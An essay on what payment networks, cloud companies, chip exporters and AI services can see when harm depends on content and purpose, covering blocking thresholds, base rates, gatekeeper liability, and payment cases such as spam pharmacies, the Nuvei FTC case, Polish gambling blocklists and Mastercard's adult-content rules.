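# What control points can see, and what they miss, when harm depends on content and purpose

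## Control points, their records and four ways they miss the harm

A control point, which some writers call a "chokepoint", is a service or supplier that many activities must pass through and that can refuse, record or report them. Card networks, chip makers, cloud computing companies and AI services are control points. Governments like to enforce rules there because a handful of companies is easier to reach than their millions of users.

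Two acts can look identical at a control point and still differ in the harm they do. Suppose two people each pay $80 by card to the same online pharmacy on the same afternoon. One receives the heart medicine she ordered. The other receives tablets with no active ingredient, because the pharmacy had run short and filled his order from a cheaper supplier. The card network's data on the two payments differ only in the customers' names, so nobody could tell from the data which customer was in danger.

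The *record* of an act is everything the control point observes about it. This might include the amount and merchant of a payment, or the text of a request to an AI service and the account that sent it. *Content* is what someone sells, computes, writes or shows, as distinct from who does it and how much. In the pharmacy example, the content is the tablets, which are missing from the record. *Purpose* is what the content is for, which the content may not reveal. For example, a locksmith and a burglar could use the same page on how to open a lock.

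A fact is *legible* when the control point holds it in a form it can read, compare and act on. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility "a central problem in statecraft". A state that wants to tax or conscript people must first turn complicated local customs of naming, measuring and owning into standard entries that a distant official can use. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), a Cato Unbound essay, he added that large-scale capitalism simplifies just as much, but that for capitalists the simplification must be profitable.

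Where the harm itself is not legible, rule-makers use a *proxy*, a legible fact that stands in for it, such as a customer's country or a chip's speed. Proxies tend to get worse with use. The Cato Unbound essay gives the example of the French tax on doors and windows, which dates from the 1790s. An assessor could estimate the size of a house by counting its openings from outside. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover its losses by raising the rate per opening, so the tax kept bringing in money even as the count became a poorer measure of size. For more than a century, living in dark, airless houses damaged people's health.

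### Where the missing fact is

Control points miss harm for four reasons. Distinguishing them matters because a different person might supply the missing fact in each case.

The content may never pass through the control point. In card payments, for example, the money travels through the network while the parcel travels by post. It may not be hard to find out what the parcel contained, since the customer has the tablets, a laboratory could analyse them, and the maker of the genuine drug would probably be glad to help. But the network has no way to get that knowledge from the people who have it and match it to a merchant's account.

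A control point can also handle content that it cannot inspect. A cloud company runs a customer's workload (the job the customer rents the computers for, such as training a model) on its own machines, but encryption, contracts or privacy law keep it from looking inside. It can still observe the job from outside, for instance how many processors it occupies and for how long. The missing information is on the company's own machines, and opening the workload to inspection may be possible, but that would reduce confidentiality for every customer who chose the service for it.

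AI services can read every word of a request, but the harm may still depend on facts that aren't in the text. A request for a program that tests a server for a known weakness is *dual use*, meaning that the result can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The difference here is whether the person asking has the server owner's permission, and better analysis of the text can't establish that. The user can claim to have permission, but so can an attacker, so the claim is useful only if it comes from someone the service has reason to believe.

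Any harmful use of a chip comes after the exporter has sold it. The hardware will work for years, and the buyer may resell it, rent it out or put it to a new use. At the time of sale, perhaps nobody knows whether it will be used for harm, not even the buyer. The exporter can try to predict the use, or it can attach conditions to the sale and keep some way of checking later that they are met.

A single chain of events can run into several of these obstacles. If an exporter sells chips to a data-centre company, which rents them to a stranger who runs an encrypted job, the exporter has to predict how the chips will be used, and the data-centre company can't see what the job does. Some obstacles can also be reduced. A card network could demand itemised receipts from its merchants, and a cloud company could write a right of inspection into its contracts. Neither change would help the AI service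 much, because it already has all the content.

### When to block

A control point that cannot distinguish harmful acts from harmless ones must still block or allow each act. Suppose that a share *p* of the acts that leave the same record are harmful. Blocking a harmless act causes a loss of *f*, allowing a harmful act causes a loss of *h*, and correct decisions cause no loss.

If the control point blocks all these acts, it makes a mistake on the harmless share, and its average loss per act is (1 − *p*) × *f*. If it allows them all, its average loss is *p* × *h*. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *h* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *f*, which rearranges to:

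*p* > *f* / (*f* + *h*)

The worse a missed harm is compared with a wrong refusal, the smaller the share of harmful acts needed to justify refusing the whole group. If a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

The rule is old in medicine, where it guides the decision whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which a doctor who can get no further diagnostic information should treat when the probability of disease exceeds *H* / (*H* + *B*), where *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy person and *B* the net benefit of treating a sick one. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* applies the same relation in reverse: a doctor who treats at a 5% risk implicitly judges leaving the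 disease untreated to be 19 times worse than treating unnecessarily. In machine learning, the rule appears in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which covers decisions where different errors carry different penalties.

The formula is less popular with doctors than one might expect. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. They suggest several explanations. One, which also applies to control points, is that the original model did not explicitly include the values of the person deciding, and people weigh the two kinds of error differently. There is no agreed weight for a shop losing its card account by mistake, or for an AI service failing to report a threat.

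No one knows *p* very precisely either. A company finds out about harmful acts it allowed when a victim complains or the police contact it. It learns almost nothing about whether the acts it blocked would have been harmful because, for example, when it refuses a payment, no parcel is sent that someone could inspect.

Even with perfect knowledge of all three numbers, some loss remains. Suppose 1,000 acts share a record, 20 of them are harmful, and *f* is 1 and *h* is 19. The harmful share is 2%, below the 5% threshold, so the control point should allow all of them and accept a loss of 20 × 19 = 380. Blocking them all would cost 980. Blocking some at random would cost something in between. No analysis of the record can get below 380, because analysis works on differences between records and these records have none. (Better analysis does help when two records differ in some detail that nobody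 has yet thought to use.)

Suppose one more fact about each customer divides the 1,000 acts into a group of 100 with 18 harmful ones and a group of 900 with 2. The control point should block the smaller group, where the harmful share is 18%, and allow the larger. It then wrongly blocks 82 harmless acts and misses 2 harmful ones, for a total loss of 82 + 38 = 120, which is 260 less than without the extra fact.

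So the extra fact is worth having if collecting it costs less than 260 across all 1,000 acts, or 0.26 per act. That cost includes more than paperwork. The 980 people who did nothing wrong also have to hand over the information, wait while somebody checks it, and risk having it leaked. Some will not have the right document, and some will go elsewhere. If the fact is easy to fake, the saving will shrink as well, because the people behind the 18 harmful acts will learn to give whatever answer puts them in the larger group.

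### Why rare harms defeat accurate checks

At most control points nearly everyone is harmless, so even a good check is unreliable. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are harmful. Its check catches 90% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 harmful accounts and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Each of the 9,999 is a *false positive*, a harmless act or person that a check flags as harmful.

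When the same check is run on a group of 1,000 accounts that contains the same 100 harmful ones, it flags 90 harmful accounts and 9 harmless ones, so ten flags out of eleven are right. The check is no better than before. Only the *base rate*, the share of harmful acts or people among all those checked, has changed, from 0.01% to 10%. In the large group, shutting every flagged account would make sense only if missing a harmful account were more than 111 times as bad as shutting a harmless one. In the small group, it would make sense if missing a harmful account were anything more than a tenth as bad.

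People are bad at estimating such probabilities. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the standard medical example. A test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson admits was surprising.

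The paper is about software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten entries, so about 20 entries in the million are suspicious. Even a detector that caught all of them would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. Axelsson made clear that these figures rest on assumptions about a hypothetical office, but the conclusion depends little on them as long as intrusions are rare.

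Axelsson also found that the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate, and the same is true for the million accounts. If the check caught all 100 harmful accounts instead of 90, the share of correct flags would rise only from 0.9% to 1%. If it still missed ten but wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless accounts instead of 1%, the share would rise to about 8%. To match the small group's result, the check would have to cut false flags about a thousandfold.

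Nobody has to act on every flag, however. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, which looks at the base rate of hackers among users, points out that a firm pays heavily for false alarms if it acts on every signal but gets no benefit from the system if it ignores the signals. It proposes policies for how long to wait before responding. Another option is to check the 10,089 flagged accounts a second time. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, it leaves 81 harmful accounts and about 100 harmless ones, so nearly half the remaining flags are right. But the errors will be unrelated only if the second check uses different facts. Running a similar model over the same record would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

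Someone also had to select the group of 1,000 accounts, which meant knowing enough to exclude 999,000 harmless accounts without excluding any harmful ones. A brand owner's list of shops that sell fakes or a tip from the police might provide that knowledge, but both come from outside the control point.

### Kraakman's conditions for gatekeepers

All this concerns what a control point can work out. Whether the law should make it act is a separate question, and the usual starting place is an article that the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman published in 1986. A *gatekeeper*, in this literature, is a private party whom the law makes responsible for stopping other people's misconduct by withholding its service. Kraakman had lawyers and accountants in mind, who can refuse to help with a fraudulent deal. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, carried the framework over to the internet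 and quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty. In plainer words, they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers would deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

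The condition about penalties is there because punishing the wrongdoer is the more obvious course, though it often fails online. Zittrain gives the example of the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997, which let US prosecutors charge people who shared copyrighted works without seeking profit. Congress did not fund enforcement to match, and the law alone did not return copying to its level before computer networks.

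Private incentives are hard to get right because the company that decides does not bear the full costs *f* and *h*. Suppose a wrong refusal costs society 100 and a wrong approval costs it 900, so the right threshold is 10%. The company loses only its fee, say 5, when it turns an honest customer away. If the law makes it pay nothing for harmful acts, it has no financial reason to refuse anybody. If it must pay the full 900, its threshold drops to 5/905, or about 0.6%, and it will refuse groups of customers of whom 99% are honest. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, who argues that strict liability would make online gatekeepers overcautious in this way.

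Reliability depends on what else the wrongdoer can do. If a refused customer goes to a competitor, the refusal has prevented very little, and the *h* in the formula should include only the harm that blocking averts. Sometimes the control point disappears, as in Zittrain's example of the file-sharing programs of the early 2000s. Newer versions connected users directly to one another, which often left no central website or service for a court to shut down.

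Whether a control point can meet the last condition, detection at reasonable cost, depends on what its records contain. Kraakman distinguished three roles. Whistleblowers report misconduct. Bouncers turn people away on simple grounds. Chaperones have long relationships with clients, know them well, and watch and influence what they do. An accountant can be a chaperone. A card network that has an amount, a date and a merchant code is equipped to be a bouncer, using proxies to decide whom to turn away. Zittrain observes that the operator of an online message board who had to act as a chaperone would need to know the material passing through the system and be able to judge whether it was true.

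The law can also discourage a company from looking at what its users do. In 1991 a US court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller, with little responsibility for what its users wrote, because the court believed (wrongly, according to Zittrain) that CompuServe could not screen uploads in advance. In 1995 a New York court gave the rival service Prodigy the heavier responsibility of a publisher, because Prodigy did try to remove objectionable messages. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might prefer to become more passive as a result. Congress overrode that decision in 1996, but wherever liability depends on what a company knows, the company still has a reason to record less.

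Kraakman added the burdens on innocent third parties to the balance, such as the way a gatekeeping duty complicates the gatekeeper's dealings with everyone else. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, still considers the tradition too narrow. She argues that it treats people seeking access mainly as possible wrongdoers and largely neglects their rights, which matter a good deal when the gatekeeper is a search engine or an internet provider and a refusal can cut someone off from public debate. Her objection bears on *f*, most of which falls on the person refused, and neither the company nor the regulator has to find out how large it was.

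## Card payments for spam-advertised drugs and counterfeits

A card payment involves at least five parties: the buyer, the buyer's bank (the *issuer*), a network such as Visa or Mastercard, the seller's bank (the *acquirer*) and the seller (the *merchant*). The acquirer gives the merchant access to the network and is responsible to the network for how the merchant uses it.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) traces an online purchase. The buyer types a card number into a web form, and the merchant sends the number and the price to the acquirer. The first six digits identify the issuer, so the network can carry the acquirer's request to the right bank. The issuer then decides whether to authorise the payment. It can consider the amount, the buyer's balance, the acquirer's identity and country, and the *merchant category code*, a four-digit number for the merchant's line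 of business. If it approves, it puts a hold on the money. The money moves perhaps a day later, when the banks settle a batch of payments. If the merchant never asks for settlement, the hold lapses and the buyer is not charged.

The record now contains the amount, the date, the acquirer, an identifier for the merchant's account, a line of text for the buyer's statement and the category code. It has no entry for the goods. Code 5912, "drug stores and pharmacies", covers both a shop that sends real heart medicine and one that sends tablets with no active ingredient.

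The acquirer may not know much more than the network does. Many merchants deal with a payment processor or sales agent instead of the acquirer, and some of these intermediaries run the sales of several merchants through one account. The acquirer must still cover the loss if customers dispute the charges and the merchant has disappeared.

### From the spam to the bank

The best-known attempt to find out which banks served illicit sellers started with spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) asked which services behind a spam campaign would be hardest for its operators to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Seven of the feeds supplying these addresses came from outside partners, including anti-spam companies. For the rest, the researchers ran, under controlled conditions, copies of the software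 that criminals use to send spam from hijacked computers.

Automated browsers then tried nearly 15 million of the addresses and retrieved proper pages from more than 6 million. Software grouped pages with similar text, and the researchers picked out the groups that sold drugs, replica luxury goods or software. These shops used 69,002 web domains but belonged to only 45 businesses. Most were affiliate programmes, which provide the shop's design, take the payments and arrange delivery. Independent spammers bring in customers for a commission, typically 30–50% of the sale.

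The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, using a different prepaid Visa card for each, and the company that issued the cards gave them the payment records. Issuers authorised 76 of the payments, and 56 settled. All but seven of the settled orders arrived. For legal reasons the team bought no prescription drugs, only products such as herbal and over-the-counter remedies, and it did not use anything it received. The researchers could therefore learn a lot about who handled the money but very little about how dangerous the drugs were.

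One order illustrates how scattered these businesses were. The spam advertised a shop called Pharmacy Express, whose domain came from a Russian company. A machine in China directed visitors to a server in Brazil, and the payment page ran on a computer in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the tablets arrived from Chennai, India.

The banks were much less scattered. The paper counts 13 acquiring banks for the 76 authorised payments, although its list has 14 names. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, and the one in Azerbaijan alone handled over 60%. These percentages are weighted by spam volume, not sales. The paper also assumes that every site in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases confirmed with two small exceptions.

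The case for intervening at banks depends on how hard they are to replace, as well as on how concentrated they are. One Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names) had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but spammers could choose from about 900 accredited registrars, and a new name often cost less than a dollar in bulk. Web hosting was even easier to replace. The largest host ran just over 10% of the web servers, thousands of other companies offered the same service, and hosts that promised to ignore complaints charged as little as $30 a month.

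A new bank took longer to find. Few acquirers knowingly accepted such merchants, and Levchenko and colleagues found no provider willing to open a working account in less than five days. High-risk accounts are also expensive. According to McCoy and colleagues, an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale in fees, while a high-risk one could pay 10% or more. The high-risk shop's provider would commonly withhold another 10% of revenue for three to six months as security, and a merchant accused of a crime could lose all the withheld money.

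The researchers kept ordering for four months after the main study. Many programmes still used the same banks, and almost all of those that had moved went to other banks already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. This was good evidence that sellers had few alternatives, but nobody had yet tested it by closing their accounts on a large scale.

### Accurate codes

Most illicit sellers were truthful about their line of business. In *Click Trajectories*, all the software purchases carried the code for computer software stores, and 85% of the pharmacy purchases carried the code for pharmacies. The main exception was a group of herbal and replica shops, which used a vague code for direct marketing. A smaller pharmacy programme passed itself off as an electronics shop.

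Levchenko and colleagues suggest that fines may be a key reason most of the merchants were coded correctly. Visa fines acquirers substantial sums when it discovers that a merchant account has the wrong code, such as a pharmacy registered as a grocer. The acquirer can also check the code, since it (or its agent) signed the merchant up. The paper did not test this explanation, but it fits the observation that the miscoding came mostly from minor programmes with less reliable banking.

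The accurate codes did not stop the sales, because they identified drug sellers without showing which ones were breaking the law. Levchenko and colleagues proposed combining the codes with their findings about the banks. US issuers would refuse online payments in certain categories if the money was going to an acquirer known to serve spammers. As a precedent, US issuers were already refusing some online gambling payments.

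Such a rule would also turn away customers of any honest pharmacy that used one of those banks. This is the share *p* problem again. We can't estimate from the study how many customers would be affected, because the researchers bought only from businesses they found through spam.

### What a test purchase adds

A shop's website shows what it sells, and the payment record shows which merchant account it uses, but neither shows both. An investigator can connect the two with a test purchase, ordering from the site with a card used for nothing else and then asking the issuer for the record of that payment. The record identifies the account of whoever takes money for the site, and the card network can then find that account whenever it is used.

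Brand owners can do the most with this. They know which shops they have authorised, so they can tell the card network that a site is selling fakes and offer the payment as evidence. The network identifies the acquirer, asks it to deal with the merchant, and fines it if it doesn't. This procedure became much easier to use in 2010 and 2011, after brand owners and payment companies negotiated with the White House's coordinator for intellectual property enforcement. In June 2011 Visa also tightened its rules on acquirers that serve online pharmacies and raised its fines.

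McCoy and colleagues, who included several of the *Click Trajectories* researchers, tracked the results. Over about two years they attempted 676 orders from 40 drug and software programmes. Of these, 429 succeeded, with payments going through 30 acquirers. They obtained the dates and targets of roughly 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 programmes. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

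Accounts also go out of use for other reasons, so the researchers compared the two situations. They checked how the programme handled orders after each account stopped appearing in their purchases.

| What happened to later orders | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

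The clearest effect of complaints was to drive sellers from one bank to another. The share of accounts whose orders stopped altogether was about the same with or without a complaint, but the two trades differed. Among software accounts, orders stopped after 6 of 16 complaints (38%), compared with 18% without a complaint. Among drug accounts, they stopped after 4 of 32 complaints (13%), lower than the 18% without one. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that a complaint made a drug seller more likely to close.

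A seller forced to change banks still lost business while it looked for a new one, and it probably forfeited the money the old bank was withholding, which in many cases was more than $1 million. The test purchase cost a few tens of dollars.

Software sellers suffered more because one large manufacturer pursued all of them at once and complained again whenever a new account appeared. A bank that took on a software seller could expect trouble within weeks. In late November 2011, the operators of one programme told affiliates that the programme's bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. Soon afterwards, a Russian-language forum participant reported that every such programme had closed.

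A Latvian bank that several of these sellers used collapsed in the same weeks for unrelated reasons, which makes the timing a little harder to interpret. Some sellers may also have refused orders because they recognised the researchers as undercover buyers. But the pattern would be hard to explain without the complaints, given how quickly the targeted accounts vanished and what the sellers were saying.

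As the surviving sellers adapted, the share of pharmacy payments with a wrong category code rose from little more than a tenth in 2010 to almost half in the study's last eight months. Visa's 2011 rules had named the pharmacy codes as high-risk. Like the French count of doors and windows, the code was a better measure before anyone used it to decide whom to penalise.

The test purchase also has a limit unrelated to adaptation. Only the brand owner has standing to make this kind of complaint, and it knows whether a shop may sell its product, but not necessarily whether the product is safe. A complaint can close a shop whose unlicensed copies work perfectly well, but no brand owner has a reason to complain about a shop that sells worthless unbranded tablets.

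### Chargebacks, background checks and a shared blacklist

The networks also get outside information from customers who dispute payments. A *chargeback* is a payment that the banks reverse after the cardholder disputes it. The acquirer refunds the money and then tries to recover it from the merchant. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed against the payment company Nuvei, explains how the networks use these disputes. Until it replaced the programme in April 2025, Visa monitored any merchant with at least 100 disputes in a month and a dispute rate above about 1% of transactions. Mastercard has a similar threshold, and fines or expels merchants that stay above 1.5%.

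Chargebacks are good at exposing sellers who take the money and send nothing, but much worse at exposing the drug sellers in *Click Trajectories*, who delivered nearly all the orders they were paid for. Levchenko and colleagues point out that a shop that failed to deliver would lose repeat customers and put its payment accounts at risk. Someone who buys a replica watch usually knows it is a replica and has no complaint. A patient whose tablets do nothing may blame the illness. An honest shop can also collect chargebacks when thieves use stolen cards there.

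Acquirers and processors also have to investigate a merchant before opening an account, a process the industry calls underwriting. They must find out who owns the business, where it is, what it sells and how it advertises. They must also look it up in MATCH, a Mastercard database to which acquirers and processors have to add any merchant they expel for cause, so an expelled merchant can't simply open an account with another company.

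It also passes on the first company's mistakes. Reasons for listing a merchant range from fraud to bankruptcy, and the FTC notes that acquirers and processors routinely reject listed merchants as too risky. So a shopkeeper who went bankrupt without committing fraud could find it very hard to take cards again.

The FTC accused the Canadian company Nuvei of disregarding nearly all of these signals. According to the FTC, Nuvei processed more than $30 million between 2017 and 2023 for Reimage, a business that frightened people with fake virus warnings and sold them repairs over the phone. The complaint alleges that an internal report in 2015 had already found chargeback rates averaging as high as 8.5% on one card network. In early 2020, Visa fined Nuvei and warned it that Reimage was impersonating Microsoft. Nuvei allegedly kept serving Reimage and spread its sales over several accounts to make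 the chargeback rate on each look lower. The payments ended only when Reimage learned that the FTC was investigating and stopped submitting charges.

If the allegations are right, Nuvei could see that the business was a problem but lacked a reason to give up the fees. Customers had complained, the network had issued a warning and Nuvei's own underwriters had described the business as "very bad". Kraakman asked about gatekeepers' private incentives because of problems like this.

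The FTC filed the case on 3 September 2026 and submitted a settlement the next day. Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million for consumer refunds, to stop serving tech-support sellers that use telemarketing or pop-up warnings, and to screen its merchants more strictly. Payments Dive reported that Nuvei neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's website still listed the case as pending that month.

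The two commissioners who approved the case set out their view of processor liability in *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, dated 4 September (Ferguson and Meador, 2026). They argue that the FTC must prove that the processor knew, should have known or consciously avoided knowing about the merchant's unlawful conduct. They reject strict liability because even a processor that makes every standard check will occasionally take on a fraudster, and if it had to pay each time, it would stop serving new and small businesses. Hamdani predicted the same overcaution among online gatekeepers.

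The commissioners would treat a processor as knowing whatever it would have learned from the checks that card networks require, so that processors gain nothing by skipping them. A low chargeback rate would therefore be no defence if other facts pointed to fraud.

I think that is a sensible compromise, but it does give the networks' private rules a good deal of public importance.

 If a network dropped one of its required checks, a processor's legal duty might shrink with it.

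### Lists of illegal gambling sites

A state can also judge the merchants itself and give payment companies the result. Poland's finance minister keeps a register of web domains that offer gambling in breach of Polish law. The register is public and machine-readable, according to a government answer to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Since 1 September 2026, the mobile payment system BLIK has blocked payments connected with the listed domains (Money.pl, *Tych płatności już nie zrobisz. BLIK wprowadza blokadę*, 2026). The block covers both foreign and domestic transactions (Cygan, *Blik wprowadza blokadę. Zmiany właśnie wchodzą w życie*, 2026). BLIK is widely used, with 21.6 million active users and 1.6 billion transactions in the first half of the year (BLIK, 2026). Brazil's 2023 betting law similarly requires banks to refuse payments to unlicensed operators.

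With such a list, BLIK only has to match a payment to an entry, without working out what the site sells. This suits gambling because the offence depends largely on whether the operator has a permit, and the government knows who has one. A register of licensed pharmacies could do the same for drug sellers. It would catch many of the shops that advertise by spam, but not a licensed pharmacy that ran short of a medicine and sent one customer useless tablets.

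The Polish Ministry of Finance told parliament that sites built around loot boxes (paid, randomised prizes like those in video games) must be analysed case by case to determine whether they meet the legal definition of gambling. Officials can spend days on that analysis, but a payment system has to approve or decline a transaction while the customer waits.

The list leaves out any site that officials haven't found yet. It also identifies sellers by domain name, which *Click Trajectories* found was the cheapest part of the operation to replace. The block would be harder to escape if the list also identified the merchant account behind each site. A test purchase is one way to find that account.

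Other payments name only a company and have no visible connection with a gambling site, so a list of domains is little help with them. Investigate Europe's *Payment firms handled millions for companies linked to unlicensed gambling network* describes leaked records in which transfers carried the names of Cypriot shell companies. One payment firm, Paysafe, sent €12.7 million to two of these companies and received €4 million from them.

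A list also does nothing if payment firms don't apply it. The law firm CMS explains that Polish law already required them to stop serving a listed site within 30 days, with fines of up to 250,000 złoty (about €59,000). Yet in 2025, eight years after the register began, Poland's financial regulator was still writing to payment firms it had found serving illegal operators, according to Payment Expert's *Poland presses EU to end complicity on illegal gambling payments* (2025). Building the check into BLIK gives payment firms less discretion over payments that go through BLIK.

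Mistakes in the register spread just as automatically. The authorities add a site without first hearing from its owner, who then has two months to object, according to Dudkowiak's *Blocking of gambling websites in Poland*, which put the register at more than 41,000 domains. Poland's Ombudsman has called the procedure illegal and argued that it may violate freedom of speech. Bank BPS's *Uwaga na nielegalne gry hazardowe w Internecie!* (2025) warns that trying to pay a listed site may lead the bank to refuse the payment, freeze the money or block the customer's whole account. The bank can see that the domain is listed, but the ministry holds the reasons in its files.

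## Card networks and sexual content

When a website sells fake watches, the brand owner can tell the card network that they are fake. Sexual images and videos are harder to judge because their legality often depends on facts they don't show. Two videos may look alike even though the performer in one is 19 and the girl in the other is 17. An adult may have agreed to sex but not to being filmed, or to being filmed but not to publication. A video that appears to show a rape may be a recording of a crime or a scene that two actors planned. A video game can show the same scene without any real people.

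Card payments reveal nothing about the people on screen. A subscriber to a large pornography site pays for access to the whole site, so the payment isn't tied to any particular video. A test purchase like those that exposed the banks behind spam-advertised drugs would show only which bank the site uses. On free sites, advertisers pay instead of viewers. Visa said in 2025 that it cannot see the specific goods or services sold when it processes a transaction.

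### Pornhub

In 2020 Pornhub belonged to MindGeek, a Montreal company since renamed Aylo. Anyone could upload a video, and most videos were free to watch. On 4 December that year, the New York Times published "The Children of Pornhub", in which the columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos on the site that showed child abuse and others posted without the consent of the people in them.

Serena Fleites, one of the people in the column, says that when she was 13 or 14 (accounts differ) her boyfriend coerced her into sending him nude videos of herself, then put them on Pornhub without her knowledge. According to her lawsuit, summarised in American Banker's *Visa must face claims it profited from Pornhub video of child*, other users downloaded the video and uploaded it again several times, and one copy drew 2.7 million views. She alleges in the same lawsuit that she then became addicted to heroin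 and attempted suicide several times.

Kristof urged the card companies to drop the site, as PayPal already had, and Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate. On 8 December Pornhub stopped accepting uploads from users whose identity it had not verified. On 10 December Mastercard ended the use of its cards on the site and Visa suspended the use of its cards. Four days later Pornhub took down existing videos from unverified users. The total shown in the site's search bar fell from about 13.5 million videos to 2.9 million.

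Campaigners often cite this as proof that payment pressure works, and the dates partly support them, since the largest change came after the networks had left. But Pornhub had restricted uploads two days before they left, while facing both the networks' investigations and a worldwide scandal, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The removal also depended on whether the uploader was verified, regardless of what the video showed. A couple who had lawfully posted videos of themselves without verifying their identity lost them, just as unverified abusers lost theirs. The count of ten million removed videos therefore reflects how many uploaders were unverified and is weak evidence of how much abuse there was.

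The card networks had also overlooked some of the money. Companies bought advertising space on Pornhub through TrafficJunky, MindGeek's advertising arm, which went on taking cards for another 20 months. In August 2022 Mastercard (2022) told banks to suspend TrafficJunky as well. It said a court ruling the week before had made it aware of advertising revenue "outside of our view" that appeared to fund Pornhub indirectly. Advertisers had been able to pay with Mastercard's own cards, so the payments were in its records, but as payments to an advertising business. The records did not show which videos the advertisements ran beside.

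### Mastercard's rules for adult sites

Mastercard's longer-term answer was to make the sites do the looking. Verdeschi (2021), in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, announced the rules on 14 April 2021, and they took effect that October. A bank that connects an adult site to the network must certify that the site has effective controls to monitor, block and take down illegal content. The site itself must:

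- document the age and identity of everyone who appears in a video and everyone who uploads one
- review content before publishing it
- resolve complaints about illegal or nonconsensual content within seven working days
- let anyone shown in a video appeal to have it removed.

A payment network could never judge the videos' content itself, but the site can see them and, unlike a viewer, can ask the uploader for documents. Nobody at Mastercard then has to watch the videos. Mastercard needs to know only whether the site has the documents and follows the procedure, which a bank can check by auditing the paperwork.

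Mastercard kept some ways to check sites itself. According to the *Mastercard Impact Report*, which gives the view of the adult industry's trade association, the Free Speech Coalition, sites must file monthly reports and, on request, give Mastercard temporary login details so it can view paywalled material.

A passport is good evidence of age, but a signed consent form shows only that someone signed it, possibly with a violent partner standing beside them. Reviewing the video before publication may not help, since a frightened person can act willing. The right of appeal in the rules matters because the person in the video knows whether they consented and can tell the site, although only after discovering that the video exists.

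The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2021), an American campaign group, praised Mastercard for listening to survivors and rejecting profits from abuse. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a coalition of sex workers' and other groups disagreed and asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate. Their *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) argues that the rules drive sites to remove lawful material, because Mastercard forbids merchants even to "purport" to offer illegal content but doesn't clearly define what that covers.

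The word "purport" extends the ban to anything that looks or sounds like a crime, so nobody has to determine whether a video is acted. A bank that finds a video labelled as rape can't tell, and neither can most viewers. But appearance is a poor proxy for abuse. The ban covers a scene that two actors planned together, and it misses an ordinary-looking video whose performer was coerced. The site could often tell these apart from the consent records that Mastercard requires it to collect, but the ban applies to the actors' scene even with records of their consent.

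The complaint cites a survey of 105 online creators by the researcher Valerie Webber, in which 90% reported at least one harmful effect of the policy, such as a closed account, an interrupted payment or material removed for lack of documents. Some platforms shut down. OnlyFans, a subscription site that many performers depend on, announced in August 2021 that it would ban explicit content, blamed the banks, and reversed the decision within days. One creator told Webber that half of her subscribers left after the announcement.

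A survey of 105 people is better evidence that these harms exist than of how common they are, and it can't show how much abuse the rules prevented. The ACLU says that Mastercard has demonstrated no benefit, and notes that US federal law already requires producers of pornography to keep records of performers' ages. That law does little about a stranger who uploads a stolen video, because he is unlikely to keep such records, but Mastercard's rules require the site to ask him for them.

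### Steam and itch.io

The next confrontation was about video games, which usually have no performers whose age or consent anyone could check. Steam, owned by the American company Valve, is the dominant online shop for PC games. The much smaller itch.io serves mostly independent developers. In April 2025 *No Mercy*, a game with themes of rape and incest, appeared on both. Valve withdrew it from sale in Britain, Canada and Australia, its developer then withdrew it everywhere, and itch.io banned it.

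Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, said it had found hundreds of similar games on Steam. By its own account, it sent Valve 3,000 emails and received no reply, so it asked the payment companies, in an open letter on 10 July, to suspend all transactions on both shops until things changed. The Independent noted that the letter was ambiguous, referring sometimes to games that "endorsed" sexual violence and sometimes to games that "featured" it. The second wording would also cover a game about surviving rape that doesn't endorse the violence.

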